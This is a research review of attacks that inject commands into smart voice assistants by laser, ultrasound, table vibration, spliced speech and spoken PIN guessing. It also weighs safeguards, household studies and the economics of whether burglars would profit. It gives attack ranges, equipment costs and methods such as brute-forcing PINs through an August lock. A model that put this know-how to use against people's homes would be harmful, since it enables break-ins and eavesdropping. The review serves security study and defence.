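The laser method has by far the longest tested range. Sugawara and colleagues found two reasons a microphone responds to light. Light striking the microphone's chip generates a current, which disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque epoxy. They still got a signal when they aimed the laser at the diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally moves with sound, probably because the light moves it slightly.

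"Light Commands" tested 17 devices with four commands: asking the time, setting the volume to zero, buying a laser pointer and opening a garage door. An attack counted as successful at a given distance only if the device recognised all four commands three times in a row. With a 5-milliwatt laser, the American limit for consumer laser pointers, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus responded at 110 metres. That was the full length of the corridor, so their maximum range is unknown. Most other devices needed a stronger beam. At 60 milliwatts, many speakers responded from the end of a 50-metre corridor, while the iPad responded at up to 20 metres, the iPhone XR at up to 10, and the Samsung Galaxy S9 and Google Pixel 2 at up to 5.

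The attack stops working suddenly as the distance grows. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

The researchers ran these tests in favourable conditions. They used corridors closed to other people, with background noise of about 46 decibels, and mounted each target on a tripod with its microphone facing the beam. In a harder test, they aimed a 5-milliwatt beam from a bell tower at a Google Home standing upright on a fourth-floor window sill 75 metres away. The command got through a closed double-glazed window, even though wind made the beam wobble. They had to work at night for safety, and they used a telescope to find the microphone openings.

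The parts are fairly cheap. The Light Commands website lists a laser pointer at $13.99, a driver that controls its brightness at $339 and a sound amplifier at $27.99, which comes to $380.98. A $199.95 telephoto lens for long distances brings the total to $580.93. This excludes a computer to play the command, the geared tripod head and the telescope, but the price would deter few burglars. In the paper, a similar low-cost set-up worked at 15 metres without the telephoto lens and at 110 metres with it.

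The skill to aim the laser and a position with a clear view of the device are harder to obtain than the equipment. The beam has to strike the microphone's small opening, and it cannot pass through walls or curtains. Sugawara and colleagues reduced the need for careful aim with a modified flashlight whose beam covered the whole speaker, but its range was about ten metres. They also acknowledge that phones and watches would be particularly difficult targets because people carry them around. A smart speaker near a window is a much easier target because it may stay in the same place for years.

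### Sound from the victim's own loudspeakers

Attacks that use ultrasound, table vibrations or lasers require the attacker or a planted device to be fairly close to each victim. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (2023), Xia, Chen and Xu tried to remove that requirement by using loudspeakers the victim already owns. The attacker hides a command in the audio of an app, a website or an online video. When the victim's computer plays it, an Alexa device in the same room may carry out the command. In another version, a phone plays the signal to its own microphone.

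Ordinary loudspeakers can produce frequencies up to about 22 kilohertz. Xia and colleagues treat everything above 16 kilohertz as inaudible, which leaves a band 6 kilohertz wide. A spoken command takes up about 6 kilohertz, but DolphinAttack combines it with a tone in a way that produces two mirror-image copies, which together need 12. Xia and colleagues transmitted only one copy, which fits in the band. The greatest distance they list between loudspeaker and microphone is 4.6 metres.

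"Inaudible" may be too strong a word for NUIT, whose band includes the whole range from 18 to 20 kilohertz. Zhang and colleagues avoided that range because children can hear it.

This method comes closest to a scalable attack, since one video could play in thousands of homes. However, the sound has to be loud enough where the assistant is, and somebody has to choose to open the app, website or video. If the assistant checks whose voice it hears, the attacker also needs a recording that passes as that owner saying the wake phrase, which removes most of the advantage of a mass broadcast. The attacker needs no such recording for a smart speaker that accepts "Alexa" in any voice.

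### Commands assembled from the owner's speech

He, Kundu and Ahamad (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants*, investigated how much recorded speech an attacker would need to imitate an owner. They cut recordings into short pieces, each running from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next, and joined the pieces to form commands, which could include words the owner had never said. The method needs little computing power and can work with speech from a podcast, a lecture or a robocall.

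Researchers ran more than 1,000 automated trials on Alexa with 20 voices, half male and half female, with different accents. When the recordings contained all the necessary pieces, Alexa recognised 93.8% of the commands. For 90% of the users, it reported the highest confidence that the voice belonged to the enrolled person. When the application required high confidence, half of the commands succeeded with 30 seconds of the target's speech, and 80% succeeded with four minutes.

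For privacy reasons, the researchers enrolled each user with a synthetic voice modelled on a real speaker, and attacked that profile with the speaker's real recordings. The match might be better or worse against people who enrolled in person. The attack also assumes that the criminal has already infected a computer close enough to the Alexa device to play commands to it. The method solves voice matching, but the commands are ordinary audible sound, so people nearby could hear them.

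Phones were harder to attack. Wang and colleagues collected speech from ten volunteers and used voice-conversion models and two commercial cloning services to imitate them saying the wake phrase. None of the clones made from a short sample woke Siri or Bixby. The best clones needed more than 20 recordings of the victim, and at least half of those clones still failed. Earlier, Sugawara and colleagues found that one of 18 stock computer voices was close enough to a female volunteer's to wake each of the four phones and tablets they tested. Voice matching may have improved between the two studies, but the earlier one enrolled only one voice, which is too few to be sure.

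### How the methods compare

The table sets the studies side by side. A dash marks a gap in the comparison.

| Method and study | Range | Line of sight | Hardware | What the attacker must know or have | Background noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled speech, Carlini and colleagues (2016) | Up to 3.5 m | Not needed | Ordinary loudspeakers | Test access to the recogniser | 53 dB room, 73 dB with added noise | 60% recognised |
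| Same method, Wang and colleagues (2023) | 0.5 m | Not needed | Portable loudspeaker | Test access to the recogniser | – | 0 to 2 of 10, depending on the assistant |
| Ultrasound, Zhang and colleagues (2017) | Up to 1.75 m | Needed | Ultrasonic speaker and amplifier | Device model | – | Each kind of attack worked on at least one system |
| Long-range ultrasound (2018) | 7.62 m | Needed | 61 loudspeakers | – | – | – |
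| Table vibration, *SUAD* (2025) | Across a table | Not needed | Hidden transmitter and six microphones | Access to the table, about 5 seconds of the owner's speech | – | Over 89.8% activation on six phones |
| Laser, Sugawara and colleagues (2020) | 110 m or more for two speakers, 5 to 20 m for phones and a tablet | Needed | About $381, or $581 with a long lens | Device model and position of its microphones | 46 dB | All four commands, three times in a row |
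| Near-ultrasound, Xia and colleagues (2023) | Attacker anywhere, loudspeaker within 4.6 m | Not needed | None beyond the victim's own | A way to make the victim play the sound, sometimes a voice sample | – | Feasible, but failed on the iPhone 6 Plus |
| Assembled speech, He and colleagues (2024) | Same room as an infected computer | Not needed | None beyond the victim's own | Malware on the computer, 30 seconds to 4 minutes of speech | – | 50% to 80% |

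The figures do not measure quite the same thing. *SUAD* and Sugawara and colleagues both give the range of the long-range ultrasound project as 7.62 metres, but Xia and colleagues list it as under 11.89 metres. A success rate may refer to waking the assistant, transcribing the command or carrying it out. In the laser range tests, for example, a device passed the garage-door test if it transcribed the command correctly, whether or not a garage door was linked to the account. The researchers opened locks and unlocked cars in separate experiments.

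No method is best on every measure. The laser reaches furthest but needs a clear line of sight and a steady aim, while the methods that work without line of sight need something planted in the room, malware, or the victim's unwitting help.

### What the laboratory supplied

Wang and colleagues name four gaps between published attacks and practical ones. They were writing about AI-generated audio, but most of the gaps apply more widely.

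Many adversarial recordings depend on access to the recogniser's internal workings, which companies keep secret. An attacker can instead send the system large numbers of test recordings and learn from its answers, but one such method needed up to 30,000 queries, and providers limit how many a user may send. Apple and Samsung offer no public service for testing recordings against Siri or Bixby. Laser and ultrasound attacks avoid this problem because they use light or ultrasound to deliver ordinary speech. The attacker only needs to know the make of the device, which may be visible through a window.

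Another gap between experiments and real attacks is how sound travels through a room. Walls and furniture produce echoes, and sound weakens with distance. In a typical experiment, the researcher chooses the distance, positions the device suitably and keeps trying until the equipment works. Some assistants also respond poorly in noise. Wang and colleagues replayed genuine enrolled wake phrases against white noise, and with the voice only 5 decibels louder than the noise, Siri responded to 20% of them, Bixby to none and Google's assistant to 70%. A television in the background could make an attack fail in the same way.

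These attacks still face two obstacles, human hearing and defences. Changes to a recording that are strong enough to survive being played over the air are often audible to people. Some defences, such as Void, try to tell a live speaker from a loudspeaker. In one test, Void caught about three-quarters of replayed commands but also rejected nearly a quarter of live speech. Few households would put up with that, and He and colleagues wrote in 2024 that voice assistants did not use such detection. Defences are therefore a smaller obstacle in ordinary homes than in the research literature.

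Researchers also arrange conditions that favor the attack. The phone is awake, the owner is elsewhere, the account is linked to the right devices, and nobody reports the attacker. Some studies list these conditions as assumptions. None of the experiments described here sampled ordinary homes to find out how often these conditions occur.

### One home, worked through

Suppose a burglar wants to use a laser to open a garage door through a smart speaker. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration. Each is the chance that a condition holds if all those above it hold, so multiplying them is valid even if the conditions are related.

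| Condition | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| Someone outside can see the speaker's microphones | 0.05 |
| There is an unobserved place within range to set up a tripod | 0.5 |
| The household has connected a garage door that opens without a PIN | 0.05 |
| Nobody is in to notice the reply | 0.5 |
| The beam hits the microphone and the assistant recognises the command | 0.8 |

Multiplying these guesses gives 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.0005, or one vulnerable home in 2,000. If the first and third chances were 0.2 instead of 0.05, as they plausibly could be, the result would be 16 times as high, at 0.008, or one home in 125.

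Applied to the earlier estimate of 50 million American Echo devices, even the lower figure would leave some 25,000 exposed speakers. A burglar would have trouble finding them, however. The first two conditions are visible from the street, and one home in 40 meets both, but only one in 20 of those homes has a suitable garage door. The burglar cannot see which ones do, and unless he already knows the household, he would have to set up the laser and try it.

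The laser experiments provide good evidence for the last row of the table. They prove that the attack is possible and suggest that it is reliable once everything is in place. The other four rows depend on where people put their speakers, what they connect to them and when they go out, so estimating those numbers would require a survey of real homes.

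## Product tests and listening studies: spoken replies, PINs and confirmations

Two of the guesses in the garage-door example, who is home to hear the reply and whether the door needs a PIN, are about what happens after a speaker recognises a command. Researchers have tested feedback, PINs and confirmations on consumer products, and lock makers publish some of their own rules. Most of the tests date from 2016 to 2023. They are good evidence of how the safeguards performed then, but a vendor can change the rules for existing speakers by updating its servers.

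### What people understood

Carlini and colleagues played their garbled commands to people as well as to phones. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, $1.80 to transcribe a set of recordings and another 20 cents for each correct transcription. No worker heard both the clear and the garbled version of the same command. Four of the researchers judged whether each transcript meant the same as the true wording, without knowing which version the worker had heard.

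The workers understood 89% of the clear recordings of "OK Google" but only 22% of the garbled ones. For "turn on airplane mode", the figures were 69% and 24%. For "call 911", they understood 87% of the clear recordings and 94% of the garbled ones, although the researchers had believed the garbled version was unintelligible. The researchers suggested that an attacker could avoid this mistake by testing recordings on several rounds of strangers, and that "call 911" may be too familiar to Americans for garbling to hide it.

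Garbling is much more effective when the attacker knows exactly how the recogniser works. Carlini and colleagues built garbled commands for CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. Only one of the workers' 377 transcripts captured the meaning, compared with 74% for clear speech. Sphinx recognised one of these commands in 82 of 100 attempts, from half a metre away in a quiet room. The researchers also placed a garbled phrase between two clear ones and asked workers to transcribe the recording. Only 24% tried to write down the garbled part, so most seem to have taken it for noise.

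A real victim would probably understand even less than the workers, who were listening on purpose, could replay the clips and earned money for getting them right. But people can notice that something is wrong without understanding the command. The garbled commands that worked on phones were loud, and the assistant may then reply aloud, which is often the better clue for a victim at home.

### Silencing the reply

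Attackers can sometimes make the reply inaudible by asking the assistant to speak more quietly. Xia and colleagues aimed for an attack in which people hear neither the command nor the response, and coined the term "end-to-end unnoticeability" for it. In one test, a web page on an iMac played two near-ultrasonic commands to an Android phone. The first set the phone's volume to 1, and the second opened a smart lock.

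Lowering the assistant's volume to hide its replies works when the attacker's sound comes from a separate loudspeaker, which stays as loud as before. It usually fails when the device plays the malicious commands through its own loudspeaker. On Alexa, Cortana and Google's assistant, one volume setting controls both the reply and whatever else the device is playing, so an attacker who silences the reply also silences the next command. Siri on the iPhone has a separate setting for its own voice. Xia and colleagues told an iPhone XR to "speak 6%" and then to open the door, and the phone obeyed both commands quietly. Each command had to last no more than 0.77 seconds, because the assistants mute or turn down their loudspeakers soon after they detect the wake word.

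Xia and colleagues tested 17 devices. When the sound came from a separate loudspeaker, 15 of them carried out commands without an audible reply. A Dell laptop carried out commands but replied aloud, and the iPhone 6 Plus did not respond to the attack. When the sound came from each device's own speaker, only three devices, all iPhones, carried out commands silently. Seven others did so with an audible reply, and the remaining seven did not carry out the commands.

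Xia and colleagues defined "unnoticeable" by sound alone. They also assumed that nobody was using the target device during the attack, for example because its owner was asleep. Somebody looking at an Echo would still see its light come on.

Sugawara and colleagues could also use their laser to turn down the volume, to zero on an Ecobee thermostat, a Nest camera and a Fire TV device, and to a barely audible level on other devices. On an Echo, an attacker can switch on whisper mode, which makes the replies almost inaudible. On Google's devices, "do not disturb" mutes reminders, broadcasts and other spoken notifications. An infrared laser would also avoid leaving a visible spot of light, though for safety reasons the researchers tried this only at about 30 centimetres.

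The researchers found no way to hide the lights on the device, and called this a limitation of every attack that injects commands. In the laser attack, the lights also help the attacker, who can tell from their colour and pattern, seen through the window, whether the assistant accepted the command.

Carlini and colleagues had already considered beeps, vibrations and flashing lights as defences. They calculated that an attacker would find it nearly impossible to cancel a beep by playing an opposing sound wave. But they worried that people would stop paying attention to the alerts, as they do with computer security warnings.

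### How households reacted

Hardly anyone has tested whether they do. The most direct study is Esposito's doctoral thesis, *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (2023), on making an Echo speaker obey commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker can do this by connecting a phone to the Echo over Bluetooth and playing a recording that begins with the wake word.

In June 2021 Esposito visited three households in Italy, each with two participants who already owned an Echo. He put his own Echo in the same position as theirs and told them he was running usability tests. While nobody was looking, he turned the volume down, paired his phone with the speaker and pressed a button to cut off its status messages. This took 25 seconds on average. He could then reconnect from outside all three homes and play commands through one or two walls, from three to eight metres away.

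To find out who would hear such a command, Esposito asked the participants to go to different parts of the home and played one at the volume they normally used. Everyone in the same room heard both the command and the reply. So did people in the next room, except in the household with the lowest volume. There, a participant behind a closed door thought somebody was talking outside the window. Nobody further away could make out the command or the reply, although one person thought Alexa had said something.

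When Esposito's phone reconnected, the Echo announced the connection aloud. Half of the participants worked out that somebody had connected a device, but none thought it was malicious. One asked Alexa what had happened and whether it was connected to something, but Alexa's answers did not mention the Bluetooth connection.

Esposito then tested a more elaborate deception, using a skill (Amazon's name for a third-party Alexa app) he had written. It posed as Alexa, recorded what people asked and read out an answer. All six participants noticed that the replies were slow and sometimes wrong, but they blamed a bug. Several remarked that they often got strange replies from Alexa anyway. One participant saw the light blinking and restarted the device to be safe. The others carried on, and the skill captured all 41 of the participants' commands.

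The study probably exaggerates how trusting people are. The participants knew Esposito, knew that he had brought the speaker and expected him to be testing it, so a fault in his equipment was a natural explanation for its behaviour. A speaker that talked to itself in an ordinary week might cause more alarm. The study also had only six participants, and Esposito says that general conclusions would require a larger one.

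He also surveyed 18 Echo owners, most of them Italian. Only 27% knew that a green light on the device means a call is in progress. Two-thirds never switched the microphone off, and only one owner (6%) routinely took any security precautions, such as muting the microphone at night. These answers are better evidence that many owners would miss or misread a light, because they don't depend on trust in a visiting researcher.

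### Occupied homes, empty homes and later notices

A spoken reply exposes an attack only if someone is within earshot, hears the reply and suspects something worse than a malfunction. Suppose someone is within earshot for half of all attacks and always hears the reply, and one person in six becomes suspicious, as in Esposito's test with the false Alexa. The household would then recognise one attack in 12 (0.5 × 1 × 1/6). The first two figures are invented and the third rests on a single cautious participant, but the calculation illustrates how a lack of suspicion could be a bigger obstacle to detection than not hearing the reply.

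An attacker can almost eliminate the chance of immediate discovery by choosing an empty home. Later notices are harder to avoid and vary greatly from one command to another.

Malicious purchases leave the clearest trace. Esposito found that Amazon emails account holders about voice purchases, which they can then cancel. The email arrives even if nobody was home, and it lists an item that nobody remembers ordering. Victims may still blame a child or a misheard conversation, but they will have a reason to check the device's history.

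A call that lets the attacker listen in leaves little evidence. The signs at the time are a spoken reply and a green light, and most of the surveyed owners could not interpret the light. If a door is unlocked while nobody is home, the only trace may be an entry in the lock's app. People can see that lights have gone off or a thermostat setting has changed, but both have many ordinary explanations.

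The explanation that victims don't notice attacks is therefore quite plausible for eavesdropping but weak for theft by voice purchase, because a criminal who ordered goods through strangers' speakers on any scale would leave a trail of emails and complaints.

### A confirmation that the attacker can give

The simplest safeguard is a spoken confirmation, in which the assistant repeats the request or asks whether to go ahead, and the user says "yes". An attacker can also supply the answer, since the assistant accepts it through the same microphone. Esposito added a "yes" to his recordings about six seconds after the request.

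He tried several kinds of command on his own accounts, using a flaw that made the Echo respond more reliably to commands from its own loudspeaker. The Echo switched lights off in 14 of 15 attempts and called the number he had chosen in 11 of 15. The calls failed when it misheard part of the 14-digit number. All five purchases went through, although one was for the wrong item. He changed events in a linked calendar in eight of nine attempts.

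The purchases are the most serious result, because a confirmation question was supposed to prevent them. The question protects people from accidental purchases but not from someone who has planned the exchange. A conversation that happens to sound like an order seldom includes a "yes" at the right moment.

Amazon's security team rated Esposito's report as medium severity, while the American standards agency NIST scored the vulnerability 9.8 out of 10, which counts as critical. By January 2022 Amazon had blocked his method of sending commands remotely through radio-station skills.

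Random questions are harder to answer in advance. Carlini and colleagues considered audio CAPTCHAs, in which the user has to repeat distorted words or digits that are supposed to be hard for computers to recognize. They ran 50 puzzles from each of two services through Google's speech recognition, which perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of Google's own puzzles and more than half of the other company's. Speech recognition has improved since 2016, so puzzles that people can still solve are unlikely to stop an attacker's computer now.

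Sugawara and colleagues point out that a random question could still work against a laser attack, because an attacker on the far side of a closed window may not be able to hear it. The same question would do little against Esposito's attack if the attacker were also listening in. Asking a question also slows every legitimate request, which is a drawback for a product people buy for convenience.

### Which actions have a gate

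The table gives the most recent rule or test result for each action. A dash marks a gap in the comparison.

| Action | Assistant | What it required | Default | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | Alexa | A spoken PIN | Voice unlocking off | Schlage, 2023; Solity, 2026 |
| Unlock a door | Google's assistant | A passcode that the owner sets when prompted | – | eufy, 2025 |
| Unlock a door | Siri on a phone or tablet | An unlocked device | – | Sugawara and colleagues, 2020 |
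| Open a garage door | Assistants linked to an opener | Often nothing | – | Sugawara and colleagues, 2020 |
| Buy something | Alexa | A spoken "yes" | – | Esposito, tests from about 2021 |
| Buy something | Alexa and Google speakers | A recognised voice | Voice recognition off | Sugawara and colleagues, 2020 |
| Call a number | Alexa | A spoken "yes" | – | Esposito, tests from about 2021 |
| Call or text | Siri on an iPhone | The wake phrase in the owner's voice | Voice matching on | Xia and colleagues, 2023 |

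The newest information is about door locks, and several manufacturers' accounts agree. The instructions from Solity (2026), another lock maker, match Schlage's on voice unlocking through Alexa. For Google, according to eufy's *How do I use voice commands to unlock my Smart Lock C30*, the lock prompts the owner to set a passcode. The other rows are researchers' findings on particular products between 2019 and 2023, and any of those rules may have changed since.

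Alexa owners also had to re-enter their Amazon email address and password in the app to turn on voice unlocking, according to Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation. An attacker who could only speak to the device therefore could not enable the feature. In July 2023 Schlage also stated that voice unlocking of its locks was available only in the United States.

The two rows about buying appear to conflict. Sugawara and colleagues found that Alexa and Google speakers refused purchases by voices they didn't recognise, whereas Esposito's Echo accepted orders in a computer-generated voice. The default setting may explain the difference, because a speaker with no stored voice profile has nothing to compare a stranger's voice with.

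Findings about Siri and doors also seem to conflict. Sugawara and colleagues reported that a phone had to be unlocked before Siri would open a front door, but in a test by Xia and colleagues, an iPhone XR opened one in response to an inaudible voice command. The findings would both be correct if the iPhone was already unlocked. In that case, the unlock requirement protects a phone lying untouched on a table, but not one on which the owner is watching a video.

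### Guessing a PIN

Consumer Reports says Alexa disables voice unlocking after three wrong PINs, and the owner has to switch it on again in the app. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so if the owner picked one at random, an attacker who makes three different guesses has a 0.03% chance of getting it right.

That is strong protection for a single home. An attacker would need three guesses at each of about 2,300 homes to have an even chance of opening one door. A criminal who could reach thousands of speakers at once would have a better chance, but would then have to travel to any door that opened, and the other households would find that their voice unlocking had stopped working.

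People do not choose PINs at random, however. A Consumer Reports specialist warned against codes such as 1-1-1-1. If one household in 20 used one of the three most popular codes, an invented figure, guessing those three codes would succeed 5% of the time, more than 160 times the rate for random PINs. The limit on guesses also helps less if the attacker can come back. If Alexa resets the count whenever the owner gives the right PIN, a neighbour who makes two guesses a day would get through 730 codes in a year, or 7.3% of all four-digit codes.

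An attacker can find a PIN by trying every code if nothing limits wrong answers. Sugawara and colleagues tested an August Smart Lock Pro connected to Google's assistant. At the time, Google left PIN checks to device makers. August accepted codes of one to six digits, with no limit on wrong answers and no delay between them. The researchers wrote a program that read out the four-digit codes one by one in a synthetic voice. Each attempt took about 13 seconds, and the door opened when the program reached the correct code.

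An attacker who works through *N* equally likely codes finds the right one after (*N* + 1)/2 guesses on average. At 10 seconds a guess, finding a four-digit PIN would take about 14 hours of talking on average. The table uses the 13 seconds per guess that the researchers measured.

| Length of PIN | Chance with three guesses | Average time without a limit | Longest time without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
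| 1 digit | 30% | 1.2 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 3 digits | 0.3% | 1.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 4 digits | 0.03% | 18 hours | 36 hours |
| 6 digits | 0.0003% | 75 days | 150 days |

A one-digit PIN gave almost no protection, and the protection from a longer one depended heavily on audible feedback. After every wrong guess, the Google Home speaker said that the code was incorrect and asked for it again. No one at home would let that continue for 18 hours. The attack therefore needs a household that is away for a weekend or a speaker that the attacker has turned down, and the attacker's equipment has to stay in place throughout.

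At the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2020, Sugawara and colleagues reported what vendors had changed since the laser attack became public in November 2019. They listed stronger personalisation, multi-factor authorisation checks, and measures against repeated PIN guessing. They did not say which company had made each change, so the list doesn't establish that August's lock had gained a limit on PIN guesses. They also warned that some devices still performed operations without any security check.

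Another weakness of spoken PINs is that anyone in the room can hear them. Sugawara and colleagues add that an eavesdropper could pick up the PIN from outside by bouncing a laser off a window and measuring the vibrations of the glass. Each extra command that needs the PIN gives eavesdroppers another chance to hear it, and owners often use the same number for several services. The false Alexa in Esposito's experiment could have asked for the PIN. Schlage recommends changing it regularly, as with a computer password.

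A spoken PIN with a limit on guesses should stop most strangers. It is much less useful against a partner, a lodger or a frequent guest, who can learn the code by overhearing it. The case reports suggest that people who know the victim are a large part of the problem.

### Matching the owner's voice

Voice matching could in principle work better than a PIN, since the owner would have no code to remember or give away, but the tests have found three weaknesses in it.

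An assistant's voice check may cover only the wake word. Sugawara and colleagues trained Android phones and iPhones to recognise a woman's voice, then played recordings in which she said the wake phrase and a man spoke the rest of the command. The phones carried out the command. An attacker therefore needs only a few words from the owner, and can get them by recording any request the owner makes to the phone. In 2023 Xia and colleagues wrote that they still knew of no device that used a voiceprint to check the command itself. Apple, however, describes a comparison that covers the whole request. If Apple applies that comparison strictly, the spliced recording that worked in 2019 would now fail on an iPhone.

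Voice matching can also be loose. He and colleagues, who pieced together commands from a victim's recorded speech, also tested their Alexa profiles with commands in the voices of other people of the same sex. Alexa gives the skill a score of 0, 100, 200 or 300 for its confidence in a match. The wrong person's voice scored 200 or 300 in 53 of 180 pairings (29%), and 100 or less in the rest.

Each skill's developer decides how much confidence to require. Accepting 200 would let in more than a quarter of these impostors without any imitation. Requiring 300 would keep out more strangers but would also turn away some genuine customers who had a cold or were speaking in a noisy kitchen.

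The laboratory conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers fed the recordings straight into Amazon's test platform for developers, without a loudspeaker or microphone, so echoes and background noise had no effect. Requests such as a bank payment went to a skill that the researchers had written themselves, so the results don't show that any real bank would have made the payment.

The third weakness is that companies have good reasons not to make the check stricter. Carlini and colleagues expected owners to switch speaker recognition off if it rejected them too often, and they noted that everyone in a family sharing an Echo would have to train it. Esposito also objects to rejecting all synthetic voices, because some people with severe speech impairments use a device that speaks for them and could not control their homes through a smart speaker that refused artificial speech.

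Sugawara and colleagues found that Alexa and Google speakers refused to let an unknown voice buy anything, but the same voice could ask them to unlock a door. The researchers presumed that the speakers refused the purchase because they couldn't tell whose account to charge. If so, the check was for billing and had little to do with security.

### What was left open

Some valuable actions had no safeguard in the tests, most clearly opening the garage door. Sugawara and colleagues found that a garage door opener linked to an assistant often needed no PIN, even when the front door did. A burglar who can get into an attached garage may not need the front door, so the front door's PIN protects the household only if the owner has also secured the garage.

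The researchers also linked a Tesla Model S to Google's assistant through "EV Car", an unofficial service. They could then find the car, unlock its doors and boot, and control its charging and heating by voice without a PIN, but they could not start it unless the key was nearby. Ford's own service required a PIN to unlock the doors or start the engine, but it allowed unlimited guesses. Moving the car out of "Park" stopped the engine, so a thief could have emptied the car but not driven it away. In both cases, the carmaker's rule about the physical key did more to prevent theft than the voice assistant did.

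Less dramatic commands also worked. Xia and colleagues got an iPhone, an Echo Dot, an Android phone and a Windows computer to accept requests to read out messages and call a contact. The iPhone also accepted "Text Sam, I need money", a message a fraudster could use. Siri checked the wake phrase against the owner's voice but required nothing more to accept the message.

Owners can create security gaps themselves. Schlage confirms that Alexa routines, which run several actions from one trigger, can include unlocking a door. If a household sets up a routine that unlocks the door at a spoken phrase, and Alexa does not ask for the PIN, saying the phrase is enough to unlock the door. Sugawara and colleagues raised the same concern at Black Hat about routines and linked apps that users design.

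Who decides on the protection therefore depends on the action. Amazon decided for door locks on Alexa, so an owner who never opens the settings is still protected from a stranger at the window. On Google's assistant in 2019, the lock maker decided, so two locks could differ without the buyer knowing. For lights, calls and access to the lock screen, the assistants left the choice to the user. Esposito's survey suggests that few users turn on the protection, and the Missouri man whose neighbour opened his door through Siri in 2016 gave up the lock rather than set a passcode.

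PINs and confirmations are a good explanation for the absence of burglaries through Alexa's voice unlocking. They cannot explain why nobody has reported a thief using an assistant to open a garage or steal from a linked Tesla, because until at least 2020 those commands required neither.

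## Economic models and attack data: what a criminal would gain

No burglar on the public record has used a laser to open a garage door through a voice assistant, although a garage door has been opened this way without a PIN, using a kit costing under $600. Either such burglaries go unnoticed or the opportunity is worth less than it seems. Economic models of crime help assess the second possibility.

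The most useful model here comes from *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, in which Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain why most people ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm. Herley pointed out that the traditional threat model, in which one determined attacker tries everything against one victim and any gap is fatal, cannot describe all two billion internet users (his figure at the time), because they would outnumber even two million criminals by 1,000 to one. Criminals therefore have to choose their victims, and Herley assumed that those who want money choose by profit.

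### The profit condition

An attack works as a business only if

E{*G*} − *C* > 0,

where E{*G*} is the average gain from an attempt and *C* is the average cost of one. The average gain counts the attempts that fail. The cost covers finding the victim and turning the result into money, as well as delivering the command.

Suppose a burglar with a laser puts the cost of each attempt, including his time and the risk of arrest, at $50, and makes $1,000 when it works. If one attempt in ten succeeds, he gains an average of $50 per attempt. If one in 50 succeeds, he loses an average of $30. These figures are invented, but they show why a successful demonstration is weak evidence that criminals will follow. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives a similar example. Somebody who knows your dog's name may be able to guess your bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs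 would cost far more than the information is worth.

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims, *N*, barely raises the cost:

*C*(2*N*) ≪ 2*C*(*N*).

Phishing emails and self-spreading malware are scalable. For every other attack, the cost rises roughly in proportion to *N*. Herley puts anything that requires physical proximity in this group, since getting close to a million people costs much more than getting close to one. That includes shouting through a window, a transmitter under a table, an ultrasonic speaker and a laser. The laser's 110-metre range makes each attack safer for the burglar, who must still travel to within range of every target.

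Two of the delivery channels do scale. An attacker could hide near-ultrasonic commands in an online video, or broadcast an ordinary spoken command, as Burger King did. Voice matching forces the attacker to do separate work for each victim, so even a check that a determined impostor could beat may spoil a mass attack. Herley describes the same effect in computers that randomly rearrange their memory, which forces an attacker to do fresh work on each machine.

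A scalable attack that reaches millions of people also alerts defenders and rival criminals, and the criminals copy the method and compete for the same victims. If a video made thousands of smart speakers place orders, the companies could use the complaints to look for a common sound.

### Finding the right house

A criminal who has to approach homes one at a time needs to know which ones to approach. Herley treats this as a problem of classification, like a medical test. Let *d* be the share of homes that are viable targets, and *T* the success rate the criminal needs to make a profit. He looks for some visible sign that a home is viable. If the sign is *L* times as common among viable homes as among the rest, then by Bayes' theorem the chance that a home with the sign is viable is about *d* × *L*, as long as that chance is small. He needs it to be at least *T*, so

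*L* ≥ *T*/*d*.

If one home in 1,000 is viable and the burglar needs one success in ten, then *T*/*d* is 0.1/0.001, or 100 (111 without the approximation). In a city of 100,000 homes, 100 would be viable. If half of those displayed the sign, the burglar would reach one success in ten only if no more than 450 of the other 99,900 homes also displayed it, which is fewer than one in 200.

A sign visible from the street is unlikely to distinguish targets that well. In figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, and doctors have had decades of data and millions of cases to learn from. His own examples require larger factors than the one about homes. If one target in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the factor is 500. For spying on screens and keyboards from nearby, he guesses that one target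 in 100,000 is viable, which makes it 5,000. A criminal also has to find many victims before he can learn what they have in common.

The garage-door burglar still cannot see which homes have a linked door without a PIN. The earlier laser example used invented chances of 5% that a home has such a door and 80% that the beam and the recogniser work. With those figures, he has only a 4% chance of success at a home that passes every visible test, which is too low if he needs one in ten. With a more generous guess of 20% for the door, the chance is 16% and he makes money. The difficulty of finding targets therefore makes laser burglary less likely to be profitable but does not rule it out. Whether it is profitable depends on how many households link a garage door without setting a PIN.

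Someone who knows the household, like the Missouri neighbour who opened a lock through Siri, escapes the problem altogether.

The burglar could skip the selection and try every home. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, shows that this pays only if

*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*),

where *G* is now the net gain from a viable target. With one viable home in 1,000, *G* would have to be 999 times *C*. At $50 per attempt, each success would need to bring in almost $50,000.

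In the same paper, Herley works out how many victims a sensible attacker would choose. His example is a burglar who, shown a viable and a non-viable target, picks the right one 90% of the time. In a city of 100,000 homes, 100 of them viable, and with a gain ten times the cost, Herley's curve implies that the burglar does best by trying only 34 homes. About five attempts succeed and 29 fail. He leaves the other 95 viable homes alone because he cannot pick them out cheaply enough. His profit is about 23 times the cost of one attempt, or roughly $1,150 at $50 each, before the cost of looking over the whole city.

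A criminal who spends effort on each victim needs victims who have more than average to steal. Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that this approach works only when wealth is concentrated among a few people and visible from outside. A smart speaker on a window sill is weak evidence that the household has money or valuables.

### What one command is worth

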